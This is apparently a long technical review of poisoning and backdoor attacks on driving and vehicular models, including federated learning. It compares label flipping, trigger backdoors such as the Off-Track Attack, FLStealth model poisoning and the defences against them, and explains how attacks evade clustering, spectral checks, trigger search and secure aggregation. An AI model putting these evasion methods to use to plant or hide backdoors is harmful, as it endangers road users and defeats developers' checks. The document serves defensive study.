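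$$s = \frac{n_y}{\sqrt{\sum_c n_c^2}}.$$

The score is 1 if all the neighbours share the object's label and 0 if none do. The program flags objects whose score is too low for their class.

Rare scenes also get low scores. Suppose a correctly labelled dataset of whole road images has thousands of pictures of wet road and four of black ice, which looks similar. The ten nearest neighbours of a black-ice picture can include at most three other black-ice pictures. If the other seven are labelled "wet", the score is at most $3/\sqrt{58} \approx 0.39$. A wet road falsely labelled "dry" might have nine neighbours labelled "wet" and one labelled "dry", for a score of 0.11. A threshold of 0.5 would flag both pictures, and a developer who deleted everything flagged would lose all four examples of black ice.

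The results were similar for KITTI, the set of driving recordings used in two of the lidar studies. Using one pretrained network, the program flagged 4,272 of 51,853 boxes. Sieberichs and colleagues inspected the flagged boxes by hand and found that about 78% were correct, many of them showing objects partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture. Of the 303 flagged cyclists, only three had the wrong class and 12 had a badly placed box. Five different networks together found 1,195 wrong classes, but no single network found more than 655. These were accidental mistakes by annotators, and most involved regions that KITTI marks as "Don't Care" because their contents are ambiguous.

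Targeted flips are harder to find than random ones because similar pictures get the same false label. Suppose an attacker relabels a share $r$ of the water pictures as dry, and all ten neighbours of a water picture also show water. At $r = 0.3$, the chance that at least six neighbours carry the false label is about 5%. At $r = 0.6$ it is 63%, and the program would mostly flag the labels that are still correct. On a general photo collection, Sieberichs and colleagues got an F-score of about 0.95 when 40% of labels were false at random. When they changed labels to the next class on a list instead, the score dropped to about 0.6 once more than 10% were false. Unequal class sizes made this worse, because pictures of people relabelled as potted plants far outnumbered the real plant pictures.

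Other checks use the training loss. Networks usually memorise false labels late in training, so until then a mislabelled example tends to have a high loss. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many such checks on photographs and tables of measurements, none from roads. Each check was set to flag as many examples as there were false labels, a number a real developer would not know.

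When a fifth of the labels had been flipped from one class to another, the best check missed 5% of the flipped labels in a dataset with ten classes and 18% in one with a hundred. The lowest miss rates on real labelling errors ranged from 13% to 33%. A check that used only the loss at the end of training missed 49% of the flips in the hundred-class dataset, presumably because the network had memorised many of them by then. Confident learning, a popular method that compares each prediction with the model's average confidence in that class, missed between 11% and 33% in the ten-class dataset, depending on the variant. These checks do not solve the black-ice problem, because a rare but correct scene can also have a high loss.

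An attacker can teach a detector to miss pedestrians by deleting their bounding boxes from the training data, and checks that examine only the remaining boxes cannot find the deletions. Accidental omissions also make deliberate ones harder to spot. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that at least 18% of KITTI's original pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate, and that up to 66% of the label errors went undetected.

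### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

A model trained on stop signs that have a sticker and the label "speed limit" classifies those images by the sticker, but it classifies real speed-limit signs by their number. Two methods from 2018 look for this difference in the model's activations, the outputs of its neurons. Both need the suspect training data as well as the trained model.

Activation clustering takes all the examples with one label and sorts their activations in a late layer into two groups. It assumes that poisoned examples form a separate, smaller group. The method needs a size limit because sorting produces two groups even in a clean class. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) flagged the smaller group only if it made up at most 35% of the class.

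The spectral-signature method assumes that poison stretches the activations of a class in one direction. Let $a_i$ be the activations of example $i$, $\bar a$ their mean over the class, and $v$ the direction in which they vary most. The suspicion score is

$$s_i = \big((a_i - \bar a)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

Tamang tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten equally sized classes, using a white square as the trigger. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image has a higher spectral score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

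| Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class | Attack success rate | Poison caught by clustering | Spectral ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 81.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 54.5% |

At 10%, both methods failed even though the backdoor worked almost every time. Tamang suggests that clustering failed because half of the target class was poisoned, so neither group was small enough to flag.

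Tamang does not explain why the spectral method failed, but a short calculation may. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the class is poisoned and lies at a distance $D$ from the rest along $v$. The mean then lies $\epsilon D$ from the clean examples, so they score $\epsilon^2D^2$, while the poisoned ones score $(1-\epsilon)^2D^2$. At 9% poison, the poisoned score is about 100 times the clean one, at 33% it is four times, and at 50% the two are equal.

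In this test, counting the labels would have exposed the attack because the target class had doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 images, but road data rarely come with a known number of speed-limit signs to compare against. Clustering also produced false alarms in two of five runs on clean data, flagging 3.0% and 3.5% of all images.

How well these methods work also depends on their settings and on the trigger. In tests on models of program code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that the usual spectral settings were not the best in over two thirds of attack scenarios. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that triggers that differ from image to image, or whose effect is spread over many neurons, may leave no clear group or direction for them to detect.

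### Searching for a small trigger

If the training data are unavailable, a developer can search the model itself for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, from 2019, was the first method of this kind. For each class $y$, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that class to ordinary images:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_x \ell\big(f_w((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

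The mask $m$ determines which pixels of the image $x$ to replace, $p$ contains the replacement pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The last term penalises large masks. The search needs some clean images and full access to the parameters.

Suppose the smallest patches for six classes cover 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 20 pixels. The median is 97.5, and the median distance from it is 7.5. The 20-pixel patch is 77.5 away, about ten times the median distance. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) sets the limit for this ratio at two, so the sixth class would count as a likely target.

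This reasoning assumes that the trigger is small and only a few classes have one. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) notes that an attacker might defeat a comparison between classes by planting a backdoor in every class. In the example, each of the six patches would then cover about 20 pixels, so none would stand out. Another detector, K-Arm, avoids this problem by using a fixed size limit, but it still requires a small trigger. The road-unevenness task has only three classes, too few to show what size is normal. Developers should also repeat the search after compressing a model for the car's computer, because compression can break backdoor defences, a problem that *Quantization Blindspots* addresses.

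Other methods inspect the parameters directly. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers by the evidence they left in the triggered images, the activations and the parameters. No single attack left the least evidence in all three places, and attacks with barely visible triggers often left more in the parameters. One attack changed the parameters without using any poisoned data, so there were no poisoned examples for clustering to find. But it concentrated the backdoor in one channel per layer (a channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern). An estimate of how strongly any single channel can affect the output was 17.8 for this model and 6.1 for a clean one. For another attack, designed to keep this figure low, it was below 4.

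### Paths, boxes, text and moving triggers

Most tests of these methods use classifiers, but many driving models don't classify. Activation clustering and spectral signatures start by grouping examples by label. Predicted paths have no such labels, and hardly any two are identical. A developer could group them into left turns, right turns and stops, but each group would contain so many different situations that clustering might split it in two even without any poison.

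In object detection, one image can contain twenty correct boxes and one false one, so activations for the whole image may barely reflect the poison. If the attacker deletes an object's box, the object counts as background. Background is by far the largest and most varied category, so a few poisoned examples are unlikely to form a distinct group within it.

Trigger search requires a list of outputs to try. A sign classifier has only a few dozen, but a language model can produce any sentence and a planner can produce any path, so the developer would have to guess the attacker's goal, such as a sudden left turn. The trigger can also be large, as in the attack on DriveVLM, where translating a question into Chinese changes every word.

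Moving triggers are also harder to find because the standard search puts the same patch in the same place in every image. This method does not suit a cone seen from a moving car or BadLANE's shapeless mud. If the trigger is two cars passing the victim at once, it is a sequence of positions that no single image contains. Planners add another difficulty because small changes in traffic should sometimes change their output. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb should make the car brake, whereas a sticker should never make a model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. A search would therefore find many small changes that alter the output of a sound planner.

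The closest direct test used data from wearable and similar sensors. In *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025), clean and triggered recordings with the same label did not form separate groups, and activation clustering failed.

### Why clean accuracy is weak evidence

In the comparison by Tajalli and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 94.7%. With a small patch as the trigger, clean accuracy was 94.5% when 5% of the data was poisoned and 94.7% when 0.3% was. The attack success rate was 100% in both cases. Ordinary tests are better at finding label flipping than backdoors, because label flipping lowers recall on the source class without any trigger.

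A larger test set helps only if it includes the trigger. Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one road scene out of 100,000. The probability of meeting it at least once in $n$ random scenes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^n.$$

The chance is about 9.5% for 10,000 scenes, and reaching 95% requires about 300,000. The scenes have to be independent, so 300,000 consecutive frames from a few drives would give a much lower chance.

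Even then, the developer would probably see only a few wrong answers caused by the trigger. A model with 95% accuracy makes about 15,000 other errors in 300,000 scenes, and nothing distinguishes the triggered errors from the rest. If the attacker has designed a sticker that exists nowhere else, ordinary scenes will not include it, however many the developer tests.

### Evidence that federated learning hides

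Label checks, activation clustering and spectral signatures all require access to the suspect examples, which stay in the vehicles under federated learning. Running these checks on a clean dataset held by the server would not help, because that dataset would contain no poisoned examples.

Each car could check its own data. This would help an honest car whose labels someone else had corrupted, but a malicious car could report that it had found nothing. Local checks also have fewer examples to compare. If an intruder has relabelled all of a car's pictures of water as dry, each picture has neighbours with the same false label and gets a perfect score. A car that has encountered black ice only once has no second example to support the correct label.

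Encrypted aggregation, usually called secure aggregation, hides the individual updates too. Suppose three cars have updates of 1, 2 and −9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one car adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 50 for the first and second cars, 70 for the first and third, and 20 for the second and third, the cars send 121, −28 and −99. The secret numbers cancel out, so the sum is still −6. The server cannot tell which car's update was −9 and therefore, as Goldblum and colleagues point out, cannot screen the updates.

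The server can still test the combined model and search it for a trigger. This might show that a backdoor exists, but not which car planted it. FedTrident's method of subtracting an expelled car's past contributions would not work, because the server would have no record of them.

### What each remedy costs and leaves behind

| Remedy | Main cost | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting suspect examples | Manual inspection and lost rare scenes | Everything the model has already learned |
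| Fine-tuning on clean data | A small trusted dataset and some training | Much of the backdoor |
| Pruning neurons | Lower clean accuracy | The backdoor, until many neurons are gone |
| Unlearning | Usually far less time than retraining | Effects of poison nobody has identified |
| Retraining from scratch | The full cost of training | A new backdoor from any poison left in the data |

Deleting examples protects only models trained afterwards. Correcting the labels instead would keep the rare scenes, but *From Label Error Detection to Correction* found that poor corrections can introduce more errors than they remove.

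Retraining is the most thorough remedy if the developer has found all the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) stress in *Potion* that it otherwise fails, because training on the remaining poison creates the backdoor again. If 5% of a dataset is poisoned and a detector finds 94% of the poison, 0.3% of the dataset is still poisoned. The patch attack in the comparison by Tajalli and colleagues still always worked at that rate.

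Fine-tuning takes less computation and used to look more effective. The 2020 survey by Goldblum and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a whole network virtually eliminated the basic backdoors of that time. But it only weakened the newer lane-detection backdoors, and *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) found similar persistence in a search model that retrieved documents for a question-answering program. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on clean data, with or without pruning 30% of its parameters first, the answers still scored 23 to 30 points lower when the trigger was present. The researchers also planted a second backdoor and trained the model to forget it, hoping to remove the original as well, but the original remained after the second disappeared.

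Pruning works only if the backdoor and the normal task use different neurons. Otherwise it damages both, as it did in the lane detectors. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) reports the same problem with image classifiers, where attack success fell clearly only after heavy pruning had also cut clean accuracy substantially.

Unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in the data. *MUBox* (2025) timed 22 methods, 19 of which took at most a fifth as long as retraining. One took eight times as long, and another needed 428 gigabytes to store past updates. The faster methods often forgot less. A model retrained without 1,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images classified 93.4% of those images correctly. Five unlearning methods left this figure at 100%, the same as before unlearning. Another changed the model but lowered its test accuracy from 93%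 to 69%.

Poison makes unlearning harder because the developer may have identified only some of the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster designed an unlearning method for this situation that reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.4%, from 5.7% with an earlier method. Unlearning can also activate a backdoor. In the attack described in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, additional training examples keep the backdoor dormant until the developer unlearns them. A developer who must honour requests to delete personal data should therefore retest the model after each deletion.

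A low attack success rate after a repair does not prove that the backdoor is gone. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on models that three leading repair methods had apparently cleaned. After brief training on data containing a few poisoned examples, attack success rose above 80% in most cases, but it stayed low in models that had never had a backdoor and received the same training. Zhu and colleagues report that their own repair method keeps the rate low even after such retraining. The danger is greatest for fleets whose models keep training on new data, because an attacker who still controls one car could supply the few examples needed.

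## The attack types compared on the same system

The results so far are hard to compare because the tasks, the attackers' resources and the measures all differed. Two studies keep the vehicle task fixed and change only the attack, one using a detector of false radio messages and the other a model that predicts a car's path.

### A message detector under two attacks

In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025) compared label flipping with a backdoor on the same kind of network as in their earlier study of flipped labels in serverless training. They again used VeReMi's rush-hour messages, with flooding as the only misbehaviour, but this time they flipped labels only from malicious to benign.

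The backdoor's trigger was a reported position of (0, 0) on the simulation's map. The researchers ranked a vehicle's training messages by distance from this point, replaced the position in the most distant ones with (0, 0), and changed any "malicious" labels among them to "benign". The point lies inside the simulated area, so a check for impossible positions would not reject it.

The table shows the results, in per cent, for a single vehicle that trained alone. The published rates all fit a test set of 527 malicious and 473 benign messages, and the clean accuracy in the last column is calculated using those counts.

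| Poison in the training data | Triggered attacks missed | Ordinary attacks missed | False alarms | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (label-flipping test) | – | 23.1 | 16.9 | 79.8 |
| 10% of malicious labels flipped | – | 29.2 | 20.7 | 74.8 |
| 50% flipped | – | 54.5 | 5.5 | 68.7 |
| 90% flipped | – | 65.7 | 0.2 | 65.3 |
| All flipped | – | 100 | 0 | 47.3 |
| None (backdoor test) | 1.5 | 26.8 | 15.0 | 78.8 |
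| Trigger in 1% of messages | 8.2 | 16.9 | 26.8 | 78.4 |
| Trigger in 3% | 83.5 | 31.1 | 16.7 | 75.7 |
| Trigger in 10% | 93.9 | 26.0 | 15.9 | 78.8 |
| Trigger in 50% | 100 | 65.3 | 4.0 | 63.7 |

The backdoor required far less poisoned data than label flipping. With half of the malicious labels flipped, the detector still caught almost half of the attacks. That meant altering about 26% of all training messages, assuming the training data had the same mix of messages as the test data. In contrast, a trigger in 3% of messages let 83% of triggered attacks through. With the trigger in 10% of messages, clean accuracy was exactly the same as without the attack, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor. Flipping half of the malicious labels lowered clean accuracy by 11 percentage points, though it also reduced false alarms.

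The first row of the backdoor test is a control that most of the camera and lidar studies lack. An unpoisoned detector missed only 1.5% of malicious messages that reported the trigger position, far below its overall miss rate. The backdoor's success in later rows must therefore come from the poisoned training.

Some of these figures are uncertain. As the poisoning rate rose from 2% to 2.75%, the backdoor's success rate was 38%, 28%, 26% and then 58%. The share of ordinary attacks missed ranged from 16% to 36% at poisoning rates of up to 10%. Differences between training runs probably caused much of this variation. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 80% at every poisoning rate from 3% upwards, which is better evidence than any single figure.

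The label-flipping results also differ from the ideal calculation, in which a detector misses every attack once half of the malicious labels are false. The tested detector still caught 34% of attacks when 90% of those labels were false. A network that had memorised its training labels might catch about a tenth of attacks, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

Label flipping weakens the detector against every flooding car, including those unconnected to the attacker. The backdoor helps only a sender who reports the position that triggers it. An attacker can still flood the radio channel while reporting that position, but a false warning of hard braking there would not stop a car on the other side of the city.

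### What sharing models changed

The researchers then let the vehicles exchange models for 201 rounds. They flipped labels on 25, 47 or 70 of the 94 vehicles that had data, choosing them by number of connections, size of connected group, or share of time connected. The table gives the percentage of malicious messages missed, averaged over the network, with the range across the three selection methods.

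| Poisoned vehicles | Half of malicious labels flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 46–48 | 54–56 |
| 47 | 51–58 | 67–70 |
| 70 | 65–69 | 84–86 |

These ranges correct an apparent error in the published table. For any true label, the shares classified as malicious and as benign must add up to 100%. In two rows for vehicles chosen by their connections, these shares add up to about 114% and 116%. Swapping the first two columns in those rows corrects both sums and changes the missed shares from 81% and 84% to 67% and 68%.

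The table has no row for a network without an attack, so it doesn't show how much of the 46% in the mildest case was due to poisoning. The choice of vehicles made little difference.

Sharing made it much harder to fool one chosen vehicle with the backdoor. A lone vehicle missed 94% of triggered attacks when 10% of its messages carried the trigger. In the network, the attacker had to poison 70 vehicles to reach an average miss rate of 90%, and poisoning ten raised it to just over 20%. Demir and colleagues conclude that sharing provides substantial resilience.

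This is doubtful for an attacker who wants to fool as many vehicles as possible. If all 94 vehicles trained alone and responded like the one in the first table, poisoning ten of them would give an average success rate of about 11%, because the other 84 would be unaffected. Poisoning 70 would give about 70%. Both rates are lower than with sharing. Sharing seems to have protected the poisoned vehicles partly by spreading the backdoor to the others. These estimates are rough because the researchers ran the lone-vehicle backdoor test on the most accurate vehicle in the network.

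### Clustering and median deviation

To defend against label flipping, the researchers reduced each message's 22 features to two dimensions and sorted the messages into two clusters, one mostly malicious and one mostly benign. They treated a message labelled "benign" as poisoned if it lay closer to the centre of the malicious cluster. The vehicle could then delete the message or correct its label.

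In a test on 1,582 messages, of which 443 had flipped labels, the clustering defence caught 78% of the poisoned messages but also flagged 27% of the benign ones. If the other 1,139 messages were all benign, the defence would delete about 310 benign messages along with 345 poisoned ones. This result assumes that the defender knows the original labels when placing the cluster centres, but a defender who had those labels could restore them instead. Without them, the trade-off was worse, and moving the boundary to catch more poisoned messages also flagged more benign ones.

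Against the backdoor, they looked for unusual positions, using a version of the ratio that Neural Cleanse applies to patch sizes. For a coordinate $x$ with median $m$ and median distance MAD, this anomaly index is

$$\frac{|x-m|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}},$$

where the constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation if the data follow a normal distribution. The defence deletes any message with an index above 2.

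Whether the defence catches the trigger depends on where the vehicle usually receives messages from. With a median coordinate of 800 metres and a MAD of 150, a message at zero has an index of 3.6 and is easy to find. With a MAD of 300, the index is 1.8 and the message stays in the training data. The defence also examines only the position, where the researchers had put the trigger, so it would miss a trigger in the speed or acceleration.

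On average, clustering improved detection of malicious messages by 23% and the median method by 38.8%. The researchers do not say whether these are percentage points or relative gains. If a backdoored detector caught 10% of triggered attacks, a gain of 38.8 points would raise that to about 49%, but a relative gain of 38.8% would raise it only to about 14%. They also do not report a false deletion rate for the median method. Both defences ran in under a second, so computing time is not an obstacle.

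### Predicting a car's path

*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) covers all three forms of attack, including model poisoning, which the October 2025 study did not test. Its model predicts the car's own path from a camera image, as 17 points up to about 155 metres ahead. The images come from the Zenseact Open Dataset, recorded in 14 European countries, and the correct paths come from the recording cars' positioning data.

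Four of the 40 clients were malicious. The server picked ten clients at random in each of 30 rounds, so about 30% of rounds had no malicious client, while others could have up to four. Each client received 60 new images per round, because a car may lack the storage to keep old ones.

In the label-flipping attack, malicious clients multiplied the correct path by −100, which turns a point 20 metres ahead of the car into one two kilometres behind it. The researchers also tried three forms of model poisoning. Gradient ascent trains the model to increase its loss. Model shuffling swaps rows of parameters in the network's last layers. The researchers designed the third, FLStealth, to do as much damage as possible while resembling an honest update.

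A client using FLStealth first trains an honest model, $\theta_H$, on its own data. It then trains a malicious model, $\theta_B$, to minimise

$$-\kappa\,\ell(x,y;\theta_B)+\text{MSE}(\theta_H,\theta_B).$$

The first term rewards a high prediction loss $\ell$, and the second penalises the mean squared difference between the two models' parameters. The researchers set the constant $\kappa$, which balances the two terms, to $10^{-9}$. Raising the loss by 1,000 therefore adds a reward of $10^{-6}$, which exceeds the penalty only if the root mean square difference from the honest parameters is less than 0.001. The method works because a network has so many parameters that tiny changes in all of them can add up to a very large error.

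The table gives the prediction error, averaged over the last ten rounds and over ten runs. In the "loss check", the server tests each client's model on labelled images that the server holds and drops the four models with the highest loss.

| Attack | No defence | Krum | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | Loss check | LossFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 3.56 | 3.16 | 3.04 | 3.03 | 2.99 |
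| Label flipping | 7.92 | 3.38 | 4.02 | 3.62 | 3.07 | 3.04 |
| Gradient ascent | 250 | 3.52 | 7.55 | 3.77 | 3.10 | 3.03 |
| Model shuffling | 4.40 | 3.46 | 3.18 | 3.13 | 4.44 | 3.01 |
| FLStealth | 342 billion | 5.42 | 3.3 million | 484 | 3.03 | 3.09 |

The values can be this large because the error in a predicted coordinate, unlike a classifier's accuracy, has no limit. They show that FLStealth defeated the trimmed mean and FLTrust, but the difference between an error of 484 and one of three million matters little, since the car could not use either model. Krum limited the damage much more, though its error still rose by about half.

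The loss check stopped FLStealth completely. The attack is designed to produce a high loss, so a server can detect it by measuring the loss directly. The same check had no effect on model shuffling, which is designed to rearrange the parameters without changing the client's loss much.

LossFusion combines the loss check with an older method, loss-function-based rejection, which measures how the combined model's loss changes when each client is left out. The server runs both and keeps whichever resulting model has the lower loss on the server's own images. The older method can fail when two malicious updates partly cancel. For example, if eight honest clients send +1 and two malicious ones send +50 and −40, the mean is 1.8, not far from the correct value of 1. Removing either malicious client alone makes the mean much worse, so the method removes four honest clients instead, and the mean rises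 to 2.3. The loss check would reject both malicious models because it checks each one separately. LossFusion kept the error close to 3 under every untargeted attack in the table.

The test conditions favoured the defences. Garg and colleagues supplied the rules with the number of malicious clients among the 40 and divided the images at random, which made the honest clients' data more alike than those of real cars would be. They acknowledge both points. The loss check and LossFusion also require correctly labelled images that no attacker has altered.

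### The Off-Track Attack

In the backdoor attack, called the Off-Track Attack, the malicious clients added a red square to 30% of their images and moved the last five points of the correct path so that the car would turn right. The square was a tenth of the image's height and appeared at a random place in each image. With a tenth of the clients malicious, this altered about 3% of all training images. Poisoning a larger share of a client's images made its model easier to identify, and with a much smaller share the model didn't learn the trigger. Attempts to make the car drive straight on or zigzag failed.

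The table compares the prediction error on ordinary images with the error on the same images with the square added, averaged over five runs.

| Defence | Ordinary images | With trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
| FLTrust | 3.01 | 3.40 | 0.39 |
| Loss check | 2.99 | 3.18 | 0.19 |
| LossFusion | 3.08 | 3.28 | 0.20 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.24 | 3.30 | 0.06 |

The error on ordinary images hardly changed, so a routine test would have missed the backdoor. The trigger raised the average error by only 0.33, but that average covers all 17 points and the attacker moved only the last five. If the other 12 stayed in place, the error on those five rose by an average of 1.1. The score doesn't show whether this was a slight drift in every image or a sharp turn in a few.

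The researchers interpret the table inconsistently. They describe the loss check and LossFusion as effective at mitigating the backdoor, but later conclude that it evaded all the defences. With Multi-Krum the difference almost vanished, yet individual predictions showed the car still turning as the attacker wanted, which suggests that the score is a poor measure of the attack. The table also lacks results for an unpoisoned model tested with the square. The square alone might raise the error slightly by covering part of the road.

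Another test used a photograph of a person on a road in Singapore holding up a computer with the trigger on its screen. The model, trained with LossFusion, predicted a right turn away from the intended direction. With the person removed from the picture, the prediction was reasonable. A person holding a blank screen would have been a better control, because any pedestrian in the road might change the predicted path.

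### Harm, visibility and effort

In the path study, the backdoor may be more dangerous than the most destructive attack, which produced a model with an error in the billions. That model would fail any test before release, as would the poisoned braking policies. The backdoor raised the average error by a third of a point, so the backdoored model would probably pass the test and be used in cars.

An attack can be detectable from a client's update, from the performance of the resulting model, or from both. FLStealth's update resembles an honest one, but the model it produces performs terribly. The Off-Track Attack is hard to detect either way because 70% of a malicious client's images are clean, which keeps its update close to an honest one and its loss on ordinary data low. Multiplying labels by −100 is easy to detect both ways. A malicious client could change its labels more subtly, so the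 defences' good results against label flipping in this study do not carry over to label flipping in general.

Liu and Papadimitratos argue that data poisoning is inherently less visible than model poisoning because the server receives the updates but not the data. They also consider data poisoning easier, since model poisoning takes considerable expertise and means changing millions of parameters on a car's limited computer. The argument about expertise is stronger than the one about computing, because FLStealth used little computation. It made 15 passes through 60 images on top of the three that an honest client makes, or six times the work in total. Access to the learning software is a greater obstacle. A backdoor also needs somebody to present the trigger later.

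Both vehicle studies gave the attacks unequal resources, so their rankings depend partly on how much each attacker was allowed to do. Demir and colleagues counted flipped labels as a share of malicious messages but triggers as a share of all messages. Garg and colleagues let the malicious clients falsify every label in one attack and 30% of images in another. They also used a different score for the backdoor.

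### Comparisons since 2024

In the traffic-light experiment by Mia and Amini, label flipping did almost no harm under plain averaging, while enlarged updates with a trigger cut accuracy to 51.30%. This probably isn't clear evidence that the backdoor is the stronger attack. The enlarged updates seem to have wrecked the model, which a hidden backdoor is supposed to avoid. Several failed models in the same experiment, including some under other attacks, had an accuracy of 51.20%, perhaps because they always gave the same answer. The label flipping was also mild, because it reversed the order of the numbered labels, which left the middle of the three colours unchanged.

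Sagduyu and colleagues tested a clean-label attack on VeReMi data in October 2026, but did not test label flipping or an explicit trigger alongside it. They chose the number of altered features that made the attack most successful, so the results show a favourable case for the attacker.

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, though it does not involve vehicles. It tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on handwritten digits and small photographs, with two training methods and both even and uneven data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Targeted label flipping had an average success rate across the defences of 27% on digits and 9% on photographs, compared with 73% and 74% for a simple backdoor planted through poisoned data. The simple backdoor also did better than several more elaborate ones, whose settings the attacker has to adjust to each dataset.

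The ranking of the other attacks changed with the conditions. On digits, the "a little is enough" attack lowered average accuracy from 95% to 58%, while random noise lowered it to 67%. On photographs, random noise lowered accuracy from 71% to 50%, while "a little is enough" lowered it by only one point. On digits, with one of the training methods, uneven data raised the simple backdoor's success rate from 50% to 90%, but lowered the success rate of a version that divides the trigger among several clients from 45% to 18%.

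The best defence also depended on the type of attack. Under model poisoning on digits, the model was 58% accurate with Krum and 62% accurate with plain averaging. But against data poisoning, including backdoors, Krum cut the average attack success rate from 77% to 29%. A fleet operator who chose a rule based on one kind of attack could easily pick the wrong one for another.

Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, compared label flipping and a backdoor under conditions closer to how developers now build models. They took a network that already recognised ten kinds of sketches with 97.5% accuracy and had ten clients continue training only its last layer, about 1.3% of the parameters. The backdoor succeeded 22% of the time when 30% of clients were malicious, and 55% of the time even when all of them were. These rates are low for a backdoor, probably because the frozen layers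 could not learn to recognise the trigger. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.8 points.

Label flipping was effective only when the attacker relabelled most of the source class, much as in the vehicle message detector. With FLTrust and 1,000 trusted sketches on the server, the backdoor's success rate fell to 2% when 30% of clients were malicious and 4% when half were. FLTrust also cut label flipping's success rate from 12.6% to 0.8%, but it gave no protection when all the clients were malicious. Perifanis and Pavlidis found that the amount of poisoned data reaching the average explained an attack's strength better than the share of malicious clients did.
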